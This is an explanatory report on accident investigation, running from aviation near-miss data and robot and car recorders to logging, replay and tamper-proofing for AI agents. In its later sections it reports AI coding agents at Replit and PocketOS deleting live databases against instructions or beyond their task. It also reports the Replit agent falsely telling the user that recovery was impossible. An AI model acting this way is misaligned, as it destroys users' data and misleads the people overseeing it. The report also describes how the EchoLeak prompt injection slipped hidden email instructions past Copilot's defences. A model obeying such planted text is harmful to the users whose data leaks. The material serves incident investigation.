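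The FAA also had no standard definition of "too close", so it could not compare airports or track the risk over time. In 2022 it introduced a process for studying patterns of encounters, but stopped it three months later for revision. Another radar system held useful data but was used mainly to measure air traffic efficiency.

Organisations outside the FAA had less data. PSA Airlines reviewed its own pilots' reports and flight data, but had no access to the FAA's radar counts, and the pooled industry data it received was three to six months old. Its manual required pilots to report resolution advisories but not traffic advisories, so pilots could choose whether to report an encounter below 900 feet.

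The Army knew even less, with only 24 reports in its near-miss system from October 2019 to February 2025, none of them from the Washington area. Pentagon policy required the Army to monitor flight data routinely, but the programme had no funding, so the Army used Black Hawk data only for maintenance. Its pilots may often have been unaware of incidents they could have reported, because a helicopter without a collision-avoidance system can set off an alarm in an airliner without its own crew knowing. The FAA had no process for telling these crews. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had set off such alarms.

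Local controllers understood the danger and tried to reduce it, which is the strongest evidence that more data would not have been enough. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet almost collided near the site of the 2025 accident. Controllers at the tower formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing the part of Route 4 beside the airport. Members later recalled that senior managers never explained why they did not adopt the idea. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying that hotspots mark risks to aircraft on the ground.

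Other reports described hazards that investigators found again in 2025. The NTSB examined 13 ASRS reports from 2010 to 2024 in detail. Pilots complained that controllers had not told them about helicopters. Controllers described the strain of handling helicopters and airliners at the same time, as the controller was doing on the night of the collision. One supervisor reported a helicopter at 800 feet where the limit was 200. A pilot blamed an encounter on confusion about where aircraft should be when circling to runway 33. Radar could have shown where and how often such encounters happened, but it could not have provided these explanations.

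Some staff may also have held back from reporting problems. Controllers at the tower said they were comfortable using their voluntary programme, but some employees of the FAA's air traffic organisation told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety problems. One safety specialist, who would not speak until her retirement was final, said that people had not reported events they were required to report. A promise not to punish people for filing reports does not necessarily protect those who argue with a manager.

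The NTSB recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them, and promptly notify everyone involved in a near midair collision or a resolution advisory. These changes would make it harder to overlook a pattern like the one at Reagan National, although the FAA would still have to decide how to respond. On 14 March 2025, six weeks after the collision, the FAA removed the section of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts.

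## Recorders for robots and automated cars

After an air accident, investigators know that the aircraft carried recorders and which state authority will read them. A family whose household robot has failed or hurt someone can't count on the robot having a recorder or on a state authority to read it. In 2017 two British researchers proposed giving robots a recorder modelled on aviation's. Cars already have recorders, but in two American cases the manufacturer or operator held the most important data, and outsiders had trouble getting a full account from the company.

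### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Lab, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, argued in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017) that every robot should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and the state of the robot's internal systems. Without one, they thought, investigators could not find out why a robot had caused an accident or who was responsible, and the public would be unlikely to trust robots. They called the recorder "ethical" because they think it would be unethical to leave it out.

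In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) expected accidents to become more common because care robots, robot toys and driverless taxis move among untrained people, including children and frail adults, whereas factory robots mostly work inside safety cages with trained operators. No British body was responsible for investigating accidents with these robots outside factories, and the researchers doubted that the regulators of care homes and workplaces had the expertise. They knew about one accident, in which a shopping-centre security robot bruised a child's leg, only because newspapers had reported it.

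The researchers explained their method through an invented case. Rose, who lives with a care robot, falls while reaching into a high cupboard, and the robot does not call for help. Its recorder shows that it had been losing its connection to the hub that links the sensors in her home. It had asked aloud for help with this, but Rose probably did not understand the request. Some of the robot's own sensors were also giving wrong readings. The recorder data do not show why, but the cleaner mentions in an interview that she wipes the whole robot with disinfectant. The case helps explain the method but does not test it, because the researchers wrote both the evidence and the solution.

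*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) then provided a first draft of an open standard, which any manufacturer could use for free. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so recording cannot change how the robot behaves. Each entry has the time on the recorder's clock and on the robot's, in case they differ. An entry can include sensor readings, sound, camera images, commands from the user, and the robot's decisions with the reasons for them. It can also include both the position that the control system commanded for a motor and the position the motor reached. Investigators of the two Boeing 737 crashes in the 1990s lacked that pair of measurements for the rudder. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest, as they do in a cockpit voice recorder.

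The draft lets the manufacturer decide most of what to record. The only required fields in an entry are its size, the times and a checksum, a number calculated from the entry that reveals accidental damage. The fields for sensors, motors and decisions are all optional, so a recorder could comply while storing almost nothing useful. A person with access to the file could change an entry and calculate a new checksum. The draft does not cover hardware, so it sets no standard for surviving a crash. In *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), Winfield described the draft as incomplete and asked for comments.

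The researchers also hoped that the recorder could help a robot answer a user who asks why it just did something. They noted that a robot reading its own recorder would break the rule that data flows only one way. The robot's answer would also be an account based on the automatic record, so an investigator would still need to check the entries.

### The staged exoskeleton accident

Winfield and Jirotka's project, RoboTIPS, tested the recorder by staging accidents for investigators who did not know what had happened. In 2022 volunteers acted out a version of Rose's fall with Pepper, a humanoid robot. In 2023 investigators examined a staged case about a girl who had become too attached to a robot dog. A software virus had changed the dog's behaviour. RoboTIPS (2025) reports that the investigators worked out the robot's part in both cases.

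The project has described its 2024 exercise in the most detail, in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024). One volunteer played Paul, a warehouse worker who lifts boxes in a powered exoskeleton, and another played Mike, his supervisor. In the scenario, they argue and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Paul ignores advice to take a break and goes back to lifting boxes before a new supervisor arrives. A box then falls on his face and knocks him out. The paramedic has trouble moving his arm because the exoskeleton has gone stiff. The organisers had planned a loss of power as the cause, and disconnected the exoskeleton while Paul was not moving a box.

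The exoskeleton's recorder stored 12 values once a second. Four were sensor readings of muscle activity in the upper arms, and two were the resulting commands to the elbow motors. The other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. A minor fault that day stopped the recorder from capturing the muscle readings.

Two investigators inspected the scene, interviewed Paul, Mike, the other staff, the paramedic and the manufacturer's representative, and then read the data.

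| Question | Witnesses in the scenario | Recorder | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Paul push Mike? | Mike said yes, Paul said no | No arm movement, but no muscle readings either | Perhaps not, with low confidence |
| Why did Paul drop the box? | Paul said the exoskeleton stopped responding. His manager thought he was upset and had moved wrongly | All values fell to zero | The exoskeleton lost power, with high confidence |
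| Why was Paul working alone? | He had ignored advice and not waited for a supervisor | No information | He broke the safety rules |

The recorder was most useful where Paul and his manager disagreed. Without it, Paul's claim that the machine had failed might have sounded like an excuse. The researchers called the recorder's row of zeros clear evidence of a power loss. But zeros could also mean that the recorder itself had failed, so the researchers recommended a regular "heartbeat" entry to confirm that the robot is on and working. In this case, Paul's account and his stiff arm supported the conclusion that the exoskeleton had lost power.

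The data were much weaker evidence about the scuffle, partly because the muscle readings were missing. The recorder also measured the elbows just once a second, so a quick shove, or one from the shoulder, might have left little trace.

The investigators later wished they had read the data before the interviews, because they could have asked more specific questions. They also saw a risk in reading it first, since a log is persuasive but incomplete. Neither was an expert on exoskeletons, and they found the data hard to interpret without software to plot or replay it.

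The exercise shows that the two kinds of evidence can work together, but not how much the recorder added, because no second team investigated without its data. Carl Macrae, who led the investigation, had helped write the 2020 framework, so he knew the method better than most investigators would. A real investigation would also take weeks or months, not part of a day.

### What cars record

Most new cars have an event data recorder, usually inside the computer that controls the airbags. It continually overwrites a few seconds of data and saves them only when a collision triggers it. American rules do not require manufacturers to install a recorder, but any they install must store certain data, including the car's speed, the use of the brake and accelerator, whether the driver wore a seat belt, when the airbags opened, and how abruptly the collision changed the car's speed. The rules originally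 required five seconds of data from before the crash, with two readings a second. In December 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, increased this to 20 seconds with ten readings a second.

These data can show that a car was speeding or that nobody braked, but not necessarily whether a person or software was driving, so automated cars need a further record. UN Regulation 157, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. It requires each car with such a system to have a data storage system for automated driving.

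This second recorder stores events instead of continuous measurements. Under the January 2023 text of the regulation, it must make an entry when:

- the system switches on or off, including whether the driver turned it off or overrode it by steering, braking or accelerating;
- the system asks the driver to take over, and why;
- the car begins or ends an emergency manoeuvre, or starts to bring itself to a safe stop;
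- the car detects a collision or a severe fault.

Each entry includes the date, the time to within one second and the software version. At 130 km/h, the highest speed in the regulation's table of sensor ranges, a car travels 36 metres in a second, so investigators may not be able to tell exactly how long before a crash the driver took over. They can still tell the order of entries, because those with the same timestamp must indicate which came first.

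A driver cannot switch on the lane-keeping system unless the recorder is working, and if the recorder fails on the road, the car must normally ask the driver to take over. The regulation requires the data to be protected against tampering and to survive the impacts used in official crash tests. National law determines who has access to the data, which can be read through a standard port in the car using instructions the manufacturer must provide. New entries eventually replace the oldest, and a note in the regulation suggests room for 2,500 timestamps, or about six months of use.

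The recorder doesn't store camera images or the software's picture of the road, so investigators can use it to establish that the system was in control, but often not why it failed to brake. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, a UN working party agreed that the main aim of the data was to monitor safety and identify when the system was in control, though it could also be used in disputes over liability. TRL, a British transport research company, thinks that data on an automated system's braking, signalling and emergency stops could also help investigators judge whether the system followed the right procedure.

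### Cruise's report to regulators

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing against a red light and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi ran over her and stopped. According to Local News Matters (2024), it did not detect her underneath and tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet. She was critically injured.

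The taxi's cameras automatically recorded the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise later hired to review its conduct, found that many employees knew about it before the company met regulators the next day. But Cruise did not mention the dragging in its spoken summary to NHTSA or in the first written reports that the law required.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had not shown it the part of the video with the dragging, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise played the video to officials over a poor internet connection, which probably kept them from seeing it clearly, and its staff did not describe the dragging aloud. The firm thought Cruise's leaders had been preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed the taxi for the first collision. If this account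 is right, staff relied on the recording to convey something they already knew and could have told officials directly.

| Date | Authority | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended Cruise's licence for driverless cars |
| 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 fine |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million fine for incomplete reports |
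| November 2024 | US Justice Department | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise first offered California $75,000, although the possible fine was $1.5 million. In the Justice Department case, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record to influence the investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise entered a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but drop it if the company meets their conditions. The fines came to about $2.1 million. The suspension probably cost Cruise far more, because it stopped the company's driverless service in California. Several leaders left and Cruise cut about a quarter of its staff.

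The Lion Air captain also left out the most important facts, but he had not understood how they were connected, and others could inspect the aircraft carrying the flight data recorder. Cruise knew what it was leaving out, and it held the video.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV. Angulo and Benavides's family sued Tesla.

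The plaintiffs wanted the data the car had collected about the crash, but Tesla said it could not find them. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the plaintiffs' experts had copied the memory of the car's Autopilot computer and recovered the data with help from a hacker who studies Tesla's software. They found that within about three minutes of the crash, the car had sent Tesla a file of video and sensor data and then deleted its own copy. Tesla later found the file on its servers. Its lawyer told the jury that the company had been clumsy but had not tried to hide anything.

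Both sides then used the data. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot had detected obstacles ahead but had neither braked nor warned McGee in time. Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the car's cruise control by pressing the accelerator.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla owes $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million in compensation to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages. The case also concerned Tesla's marketing, and the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that even the name Autopilot misled drivers, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. The verdict therefore does not show how much the missing data influenced the jury.

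Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026). In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. On 9 July, Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* says the states asked the court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial, or at least to cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation, or about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups also asked the court to overturn the verdict, arguing that it would create a duty to install features that are not standard in the industry. The court had not ruled by August 2026.

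### Who holds the data

After an airline crash, a state investigator takes the recorders, so the airline and the manufacturer do not decide who reads them. The airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union can all help transcribe the voice recording, so each can notice if another tries to leave something out. In the Cruise and Tesla cases, the company whose conduct was in question held the data, and others had to ask for it. This is harder in a lawsuit when plaintiffs don't know that a file exists. The plaintiffs in Florida could prove that the file existed only because deleted data had survived in the car.

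Aviation also relies on companies at first to preserve recordings, as the lost voice recording from Air Canada 759 showed. But the airline could lose that recording only by continuing to fly the aircraft, whereas a car maker may hold the only complete copy of a car's data on its own servers.

Road crashes are too common for a national agency to investigate each one as it would an airline crash. Winfield and colleagues noted in 2020 that the NTSB had investigated five crashes of automated vehicles, and that investigators of fatal crashes had needed the manufacturers' help to obtain data from proprietary recorders. For robot accidents, they proposed a team made up of an independent lead investigator, independent robotics experts and a senior engineer from the manufacturer. This would give the team the manufacturer's knowledge without putting the manufacturer in charge, but the engineer would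 still know better than the other members which data existed.

Storing data with the manufacturer also has an advantage. A file on a server survives a fire or a wrecked memory chip, and nobody has to recover it from the wreckage. Tesla's copy was intact six years after the crash, but only Tesla could search for it. Similarly, the company that built or runs an AI agent often holds the agent's action logs.

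The UN regulation avoids part of this problem, because investigators can read the required data through a port in the car without asking the manufacturer to search its servers. In a case like the one in Key Largo, that would help them find out whether the system was on and whether the driver had overridden it. They would still have to ask the manufacturer for the video and sensor data, which the regulation does not require the recorder to store.

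## Proposed recorders for AI agents

UN Regulation 157 lists the events that an automated car must store. Researchers have proposed a similar list for AI agents, which can delete files, send payments and leak private data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) addresses a gap in the public databases of AI incidents. These databases rely on news stories and voluntary submissions, which can describe the harm but seldom include what the agent read, did or wrote while it was working.

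Ezell and colleagues took their approach from aviation and other fields that investigate accidents. One model was the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts the causes of an aircraft accident into four levels, from unsafe acts up to the practices of the organisation. They listed the kinds of cause an agent incident can have and the evidence an investigator would need to test for each.

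### Three kinds of cause

System factors are properties of the agent that stay the same whoever uses it. They include the training data, the feedback and methods used in training, and the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Another is the scaffolding, the code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools. A fault in any of these can affect every user at once. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

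Contextual factors are specific to one use of the agent, and cover the task, the tools and the information available. The user's request may be vague, or a tool may refuse a call because the agent has made too many. An attacker may also hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read, which is called prompt injection.

Cognitive errors are visible failures in how the agent handled the task. Ezell and colleagues divide them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. In their example, a coding agent adding payments to a website could overlook existing code, misunderstand what a subscription is, choose an insecure form for card details, or leave out error handling. The researchers use these labels to describe behaviour, without assuming that the agent thinks as a person does.

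Cognitive errors are the last cause before the harm, but the other two kinds of cause make them more likely. On the last flight of Lion Air's 737 MAX, the design of MCAS and a miscalibrated sensor similarly came before the first officer's short trim corrections.

### The evidence for each cause

Ezell and colleagues want developers and the companies that deploy agents to keep three kinds of information. The first is an activity log, which combines the action log with the model's reasoning trace. The second is documentation of the system, along with access to the system itself, and the third is information about the tools. The table shows which evidence they think is relevant to each cause.

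| Evidence | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and scaffolding logs | Yes | No | No |
| User's prompts and outside content, such as web pages | No | Yes | No |
| Reasoning trace, responses and actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Timestamps and other log metadata | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System documentation and change logs | Yes | No | No |
| Settings, and access to the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
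| Information about tools | No | Yes | No |

Some of these divisions are too strict. An investigator can't establish that an agent overlooked a warning without knowing that the warning was in its input, so outside content is relevant to cognitive errors too. But the table shows how much investigators depend on the reasoning trace and the record of actions, which outsiders are least likely to have.

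Much of this evidence is private or commercially sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues separate what goes into an incident report from what a company keeps in case investigators ask for it.

| | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | A redacted version, or the parts that are not sensitive | Every input and output of the model and the scaffolding, with times and anonymised identifiers |
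| System | The exact model and version, links to public documentation, settings that are not sensitive | Details of training and testing, and a log of changes to each version |
| Tools | Name, version, what the tool can do, and what it collects about users | The agent's calls, what came back, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

For a severe incident, investigators might also need to use the system itself, perhaps on the developer's premises. Some evidence, such as which accounts the agent could open, is only on the user's computer, so developers would have to ask the user for it.

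### EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues applied their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's emails and documents. An attacker could make Copilot reveal confidential data by sending an employee an email with hidden instructions, and the employee didn't have to click anything. Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how the attack chained several bypasses, including one that evaded Microsoft's detector for prompt injection and another that got around its removal of links.

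Aim Labs, whose security researchers found the flaw, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished the fix in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw was rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft fixed it on its own systems and told customers they did not need to do anything.

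Using only public information, Ezell and colleagues could identify possible causes of all three kinds. The scaffolding neither filtered out the malicious email nor stopped the confidential data from leaking, but its design was not public, so they could not determine where it failed. The attacker put instructions in an inbox that Copilot could read, but it was unclear which other emails would have worked.

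The cognitive error was the hardest to identify. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's, in which case marking outside text more clearly might help. If it instead recognised them as foreign and followed them anyway, it would probably need different training.

To choose between these explanations, investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning trace. To judge whether the fix was adequate, they would also need the change log for Microsoft's defences. Outsiders could no longer test the flawed version, because Microsoft had replaced it for everyone.

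### Comparing the parts

The tool calls and results in an action log correspond to the measurements in a flight data recorder. The log can be better in one respect, because a complete one would contain the exact text that the model received. After the Potomac collision, investigators had to work out which altitude the helicopter crew had seen and which of the controller's words they had heard. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) reports that, in practice, systems rarely store the text as the model received it.

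An agent's log only loosely matches a flight data recorder, because the recorder reads its sensors at fixed intervals, whatever is happening, while the log gains an entry only when the agent or its software does something. A tool result also contains only what the tool returned. If an agent deletes some records and the database returns "done", the log does not show which records were deleted. Investigators of the 1990s rudder accidents faced a similar gap. For an agent, the remedy is to store the state of the database before and after the call, as Ezell and colleagues recommend.

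Logs can also lack detail. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) gives the example of an attack on GPT-Researcher, an open-source research agent. The analyst wants to find the function call, a single operation in the program's code, that first let in the malicious content. But one step in the agent's log usually covers many function calls without listing them.

An agent's reasoning trace corresponds to the cockpit voice recording, since both can reveal what the agent or crew was trying to do. However, the cockpit microphone also captures incidental sounds, while a trace contains only text that the model wrote, which does not always reflect how the model reached its decision. A pilot may also question the other's decision aloud, whereas a single agent has no colleague to contradict it.

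The model version and settings correspond to the aircraft's configuration, meaning its type, software and installed parts. The change log that Ezell and colleagues want is like the maintenance log. Both help people find a fault by showing what changed recently. In Denpasar, an engineer who knew that a colleague had just replaced the sensor would have known to check it.

Crash investigators can examine the wreckage as well as the recorders, but a model running on a company's servers leaves no wreckage. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that providers sometimes update a model silently, so the version name in a log may not identify the system that actually ran. Even a developer with complete records may struggle to find the cause of a failure. After an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, "may have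 played a part" in combination.

### Running the agent again

After an AI agent makes a mistake, an investigator can in principle give the same model the same inputs, see whether it repeats the mistake, then change one input and try again. This is an advantage over aviation, where investigators can't repeat the accident flight. After the TWA dive, Boeing used a simulator and a similar 727, and people still dispute how well they matched the real flight. However, an agent's second run often differs from its first, for several reasons.

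The model's output varies even when the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) attributes this to rounding. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the order depends on how many other users' requests the provider is processing at once. A tiny difference can change one word and everything after it. A model running on the investigator's own machine, with one request at a time and a fixed starting point for its random numbers, did replay exactly, but many commercial agents use models that only the provider can run.

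The agent's surroundings also change. *Chronicle* (2026) points out that tools read outside data that may have changed, and that retries and routing affect how many times a step runs. If the provider has also replaced the model, the investigator is testing a different system.

One remedy is to record each tool's reply and give it to the agent again when rerunning it. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from rerunning the agent with the live tool. Suppose an agent approved a payment last month after checking an account. An investigator can use the old account data to test whether the agent would approve the payment again on the same evidence, or today's data to test what it would do now. The recorded reply is useless if the agent asks for something else the second time.

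An investigator can also replay the model's recorded outputs. *Chronicle* did this for six recorded failures and reproduced each run identically 20 times without calling a model. Developers can use such a replay to test a repair to the code around the model. It cannot show why the model produced those outputs, because the model does not run during the replay.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, took the variation for granted and measured how often a mistake happens. Their system uses AI agents to rebuild an incident from public reports, without the company's logs. It makes two copies that differ only in the hazard that the report blames, then runs current models many times on both. The estimated effect of the hazard is:

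harm rate with the hazard − harm rate without it

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database. According to the report, this happened because development work used the same database. The reconstruction had two copies of the software, one whose tests used the live database and one whose tests used a temporary database. Models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions with the temporary one.

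Wang and colleagues reproduced the reported harm in 89% of 108 attempted replications. Across five models, agents made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and at most 1% of runs without it. These results are good evidence that most of the blamed hazards are dangerous, but weaker evidence about the original incidents, because the system uses today's models and fills in missing details, such as the system prompt, with neutral defaults. A failure to reproduce the harm is not conclusive either, because a model that causes no harm in 15 sessions could still have a true rate of harm as high as about 20%.

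The replications can also be no more accurate than the reports they are based on. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of the 253 incident records they collected. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television programme, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

### Sealing the record

A flight recorder has to survive a crash and a fire, but an agent's log is more likely to need protection from someone who wants to change it. An administrator with access to an ordinary database can usually edit a log without leaving a trace. The checksum in the draft standard for robots' ethical black boxes had a similar weakness.

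Seyedkazemi Ardebili built a recorder for agents and describes it in *NovaFabric* (2026). It stores the model calls, tool calls and other activity from a run in a set of files. It calculates a hash of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and signs the hash with a secret key. An outside service can add the time, and the signature goes into a log that accepts only additions. Someone who edits the files can calculate a new hash but cannot sign it without the key.

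In tests, the software detected all three kinds of tampering that Seyedkazemi Ardebili tried. It captured every expected call to models and to tools connected through MCP, a common protocol. But it stored only about 65% of the evidence the ten test scenarios should have produced, because it did not yet cover some types of event. During replay, the software supplied the model's recorded responses in all ten scenarios, but only two of ten runs that used tools finished, because it could not supply the tools' recorded replies.

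Seyedkazemi Ardebili's technical report of October 2026, also titled *NovaFabric*, describes a newer version that can replay some tool results, though the tests have not been repeated on it. It normally stops a replay as soon as the agent departs from the record. It also blocks any tool that could change something unless the operator allows it, because an investigator replaying a mistaken payment might otherwise send the money again.

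Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges several limits. Whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and no later check will detect it. Even if the files are intact, there may be no evidence beyond the signer's word of who signed them or when. The record leaves out the model's internal reasoning, so it is more like a flight data recording than a cockpit voice recording. By default, an agent also keeps working if the recorder fails, unlike a lane-keeping system under UN Regulation 157.

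*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes storing the hashes outside the company, on a blockchain that neither the company nor its agents control. The logs, which may contain private data, stay with the company. An auditor can later recalculate a log's hash and compare it with the public one. If they match, the log has not changed since its hash was published.

Brömme has not built or tested the design, and acknowledges that it cannot show whether a record is true or complete. A compromised logging system could hide the real message and store the hash of a harmless one. The public hash also helps little if the company has deleted the original log. State investigators avoid much of this problem after an air crash by taking the recorder away. If an AI company keeps the only copy of its log, a seal can reveal later changes but cannot make the company record everything.

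### How long companies keep the logs

Ezell and colleagues reported that in May 2025 Anthropic normally stored organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers zero-retention agreements, under which they did not store the data unless the law required it.

Thirty days is far longer than the 25 hours that the FAA now requires of voice recorders in new aircraft. But an air crew usually knows the same day that something went wrong, while an agent's mistake may take months to surface. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product for several weeks before it makes an unauthorised transaction. With a 30-day limit, evidence of how the trouble began could disappear before anyone noticed the transaction.

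Ezell and colleagues recommend a default storage period that companies extend when an incident needs investigation. They also suggest longer storage from the start for riskier work, such as making purchases or helping with financial decisions. For customers with zero retention, they suggest that strict eligibility rules could reduce some incidents, such as misuse. These rules would do little to prevent accidents by honest customers, which may be the larger problem. Wang and colleagues found no attacker in 62 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that they studied.

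Privacy is the main argument against longer storage. A cockpit recording contains the speech of a few professionals at work, but an agent's log may contain a user's emails, medical questions or passwords, and details about people who never used the agent. Companies can remove some of this. NovaFabric, for example, searches for passwords and similar secrets, and in tests it removed all 14 types of secret that Seyedkazemi Ardebili planted. Removing personal information is harder when the incident is a leak of that information, as in EchoLeak, because investigators need to know what was leaked.

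### The EU's logging duties

The European Union's AI Act will require "high-risk" systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). These records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result.

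Article 19 of the Act requires providers, the companies that supply a system, to keep the logs under their control. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Other laws, especially those on personal data, can override this minimum.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

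| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

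Many agents will probably fall outside these rules, because writing code or sorting email is not in itself a high-risk use. Article 12 also does not mention tool calls, reasoning traces or protection against tampering, so a provider could keep a log that satisfies the article but lacks much of what Ezell and colleagues think an investigator needs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI work together. Many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do or check something, and a log of the software's actions may contain no sign of it.

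## What AI agents say about their own work

When an AI agent damages something, the easiest way to find out what happened is to ask the agent. It answers at once and in plain language, while the action log may be long, technical or out of the user's reach. Air accident investigators value crews' accounts too, although pilots can leave things out in good faith, as the Lion Air captain did when he didn't report the stall warning. Whether an agent's account can serve as a crew report does depends partly on how such accounts go wrong, and two database losses give some idea of how they do.

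### Replit: a wrong answer about recovery

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies. Lemkin had told the agent in writing to make no more changes without explicit permission. According to Analytics India Magazine, the agent wrote afterwards that it had "panicked" on seeing an empty database and had assumed its command would be safe.

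The agent also told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version of his database. Lemkin reported in his next post, which LatestLY reprinted, that the rollback had worked after all. The Stack quoted text, apparently from Replit's documentation, that lists database changes among the things a rollback reverses. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

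Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. A full action log might show whether the agent had looked up the rollback function before answering, but somebody still had to try the rollback to learn whether the data had survived. Analytics India Magazine reported that the loss was irreversible and that the AI's own logs confirmed it. Those "logs" were apparently the agent's messages in Lemkin's screenshots, so the outlet had mistaken the agent's account for an automatic record.

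The agent's explanation of the deletion has little support either. No published evidence from before the command shows anything like panic. There is better evidence for the cause that Wang and colleagues tested in their reconstruction, which was the use of one database for both development and live use. Replit's response fits that diagnosis. Fortune reported that the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent.

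### PocketOS: a confession and a trial accident report

On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, whose software car-rental firms use for reservations and customer records. Jer Crane, the company's founder, described the incident on X the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent was doing routine work in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The deletion took nine seconds.

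Crane asked the agent why it had made the deletion. It replied that it had guessed, without checking, that only staging would be affected, and that it had not read Railway's documentation. It also quoted one of its standing rules and said it had violated every principle it was given. Crane called this "the agent on the record, in writing". Some of the agent's statements are much easier to check than others.

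| The agent's statement | Evidence that bears on it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replit: a rollback is impossible | Lemkin's use of the rollback | False |
| Replit: it panicked at an empty database | Nothing public from before the deletion | Unknown |
| PocketOS: nobody asked it to delete anything | The founder's own account | He agrees |
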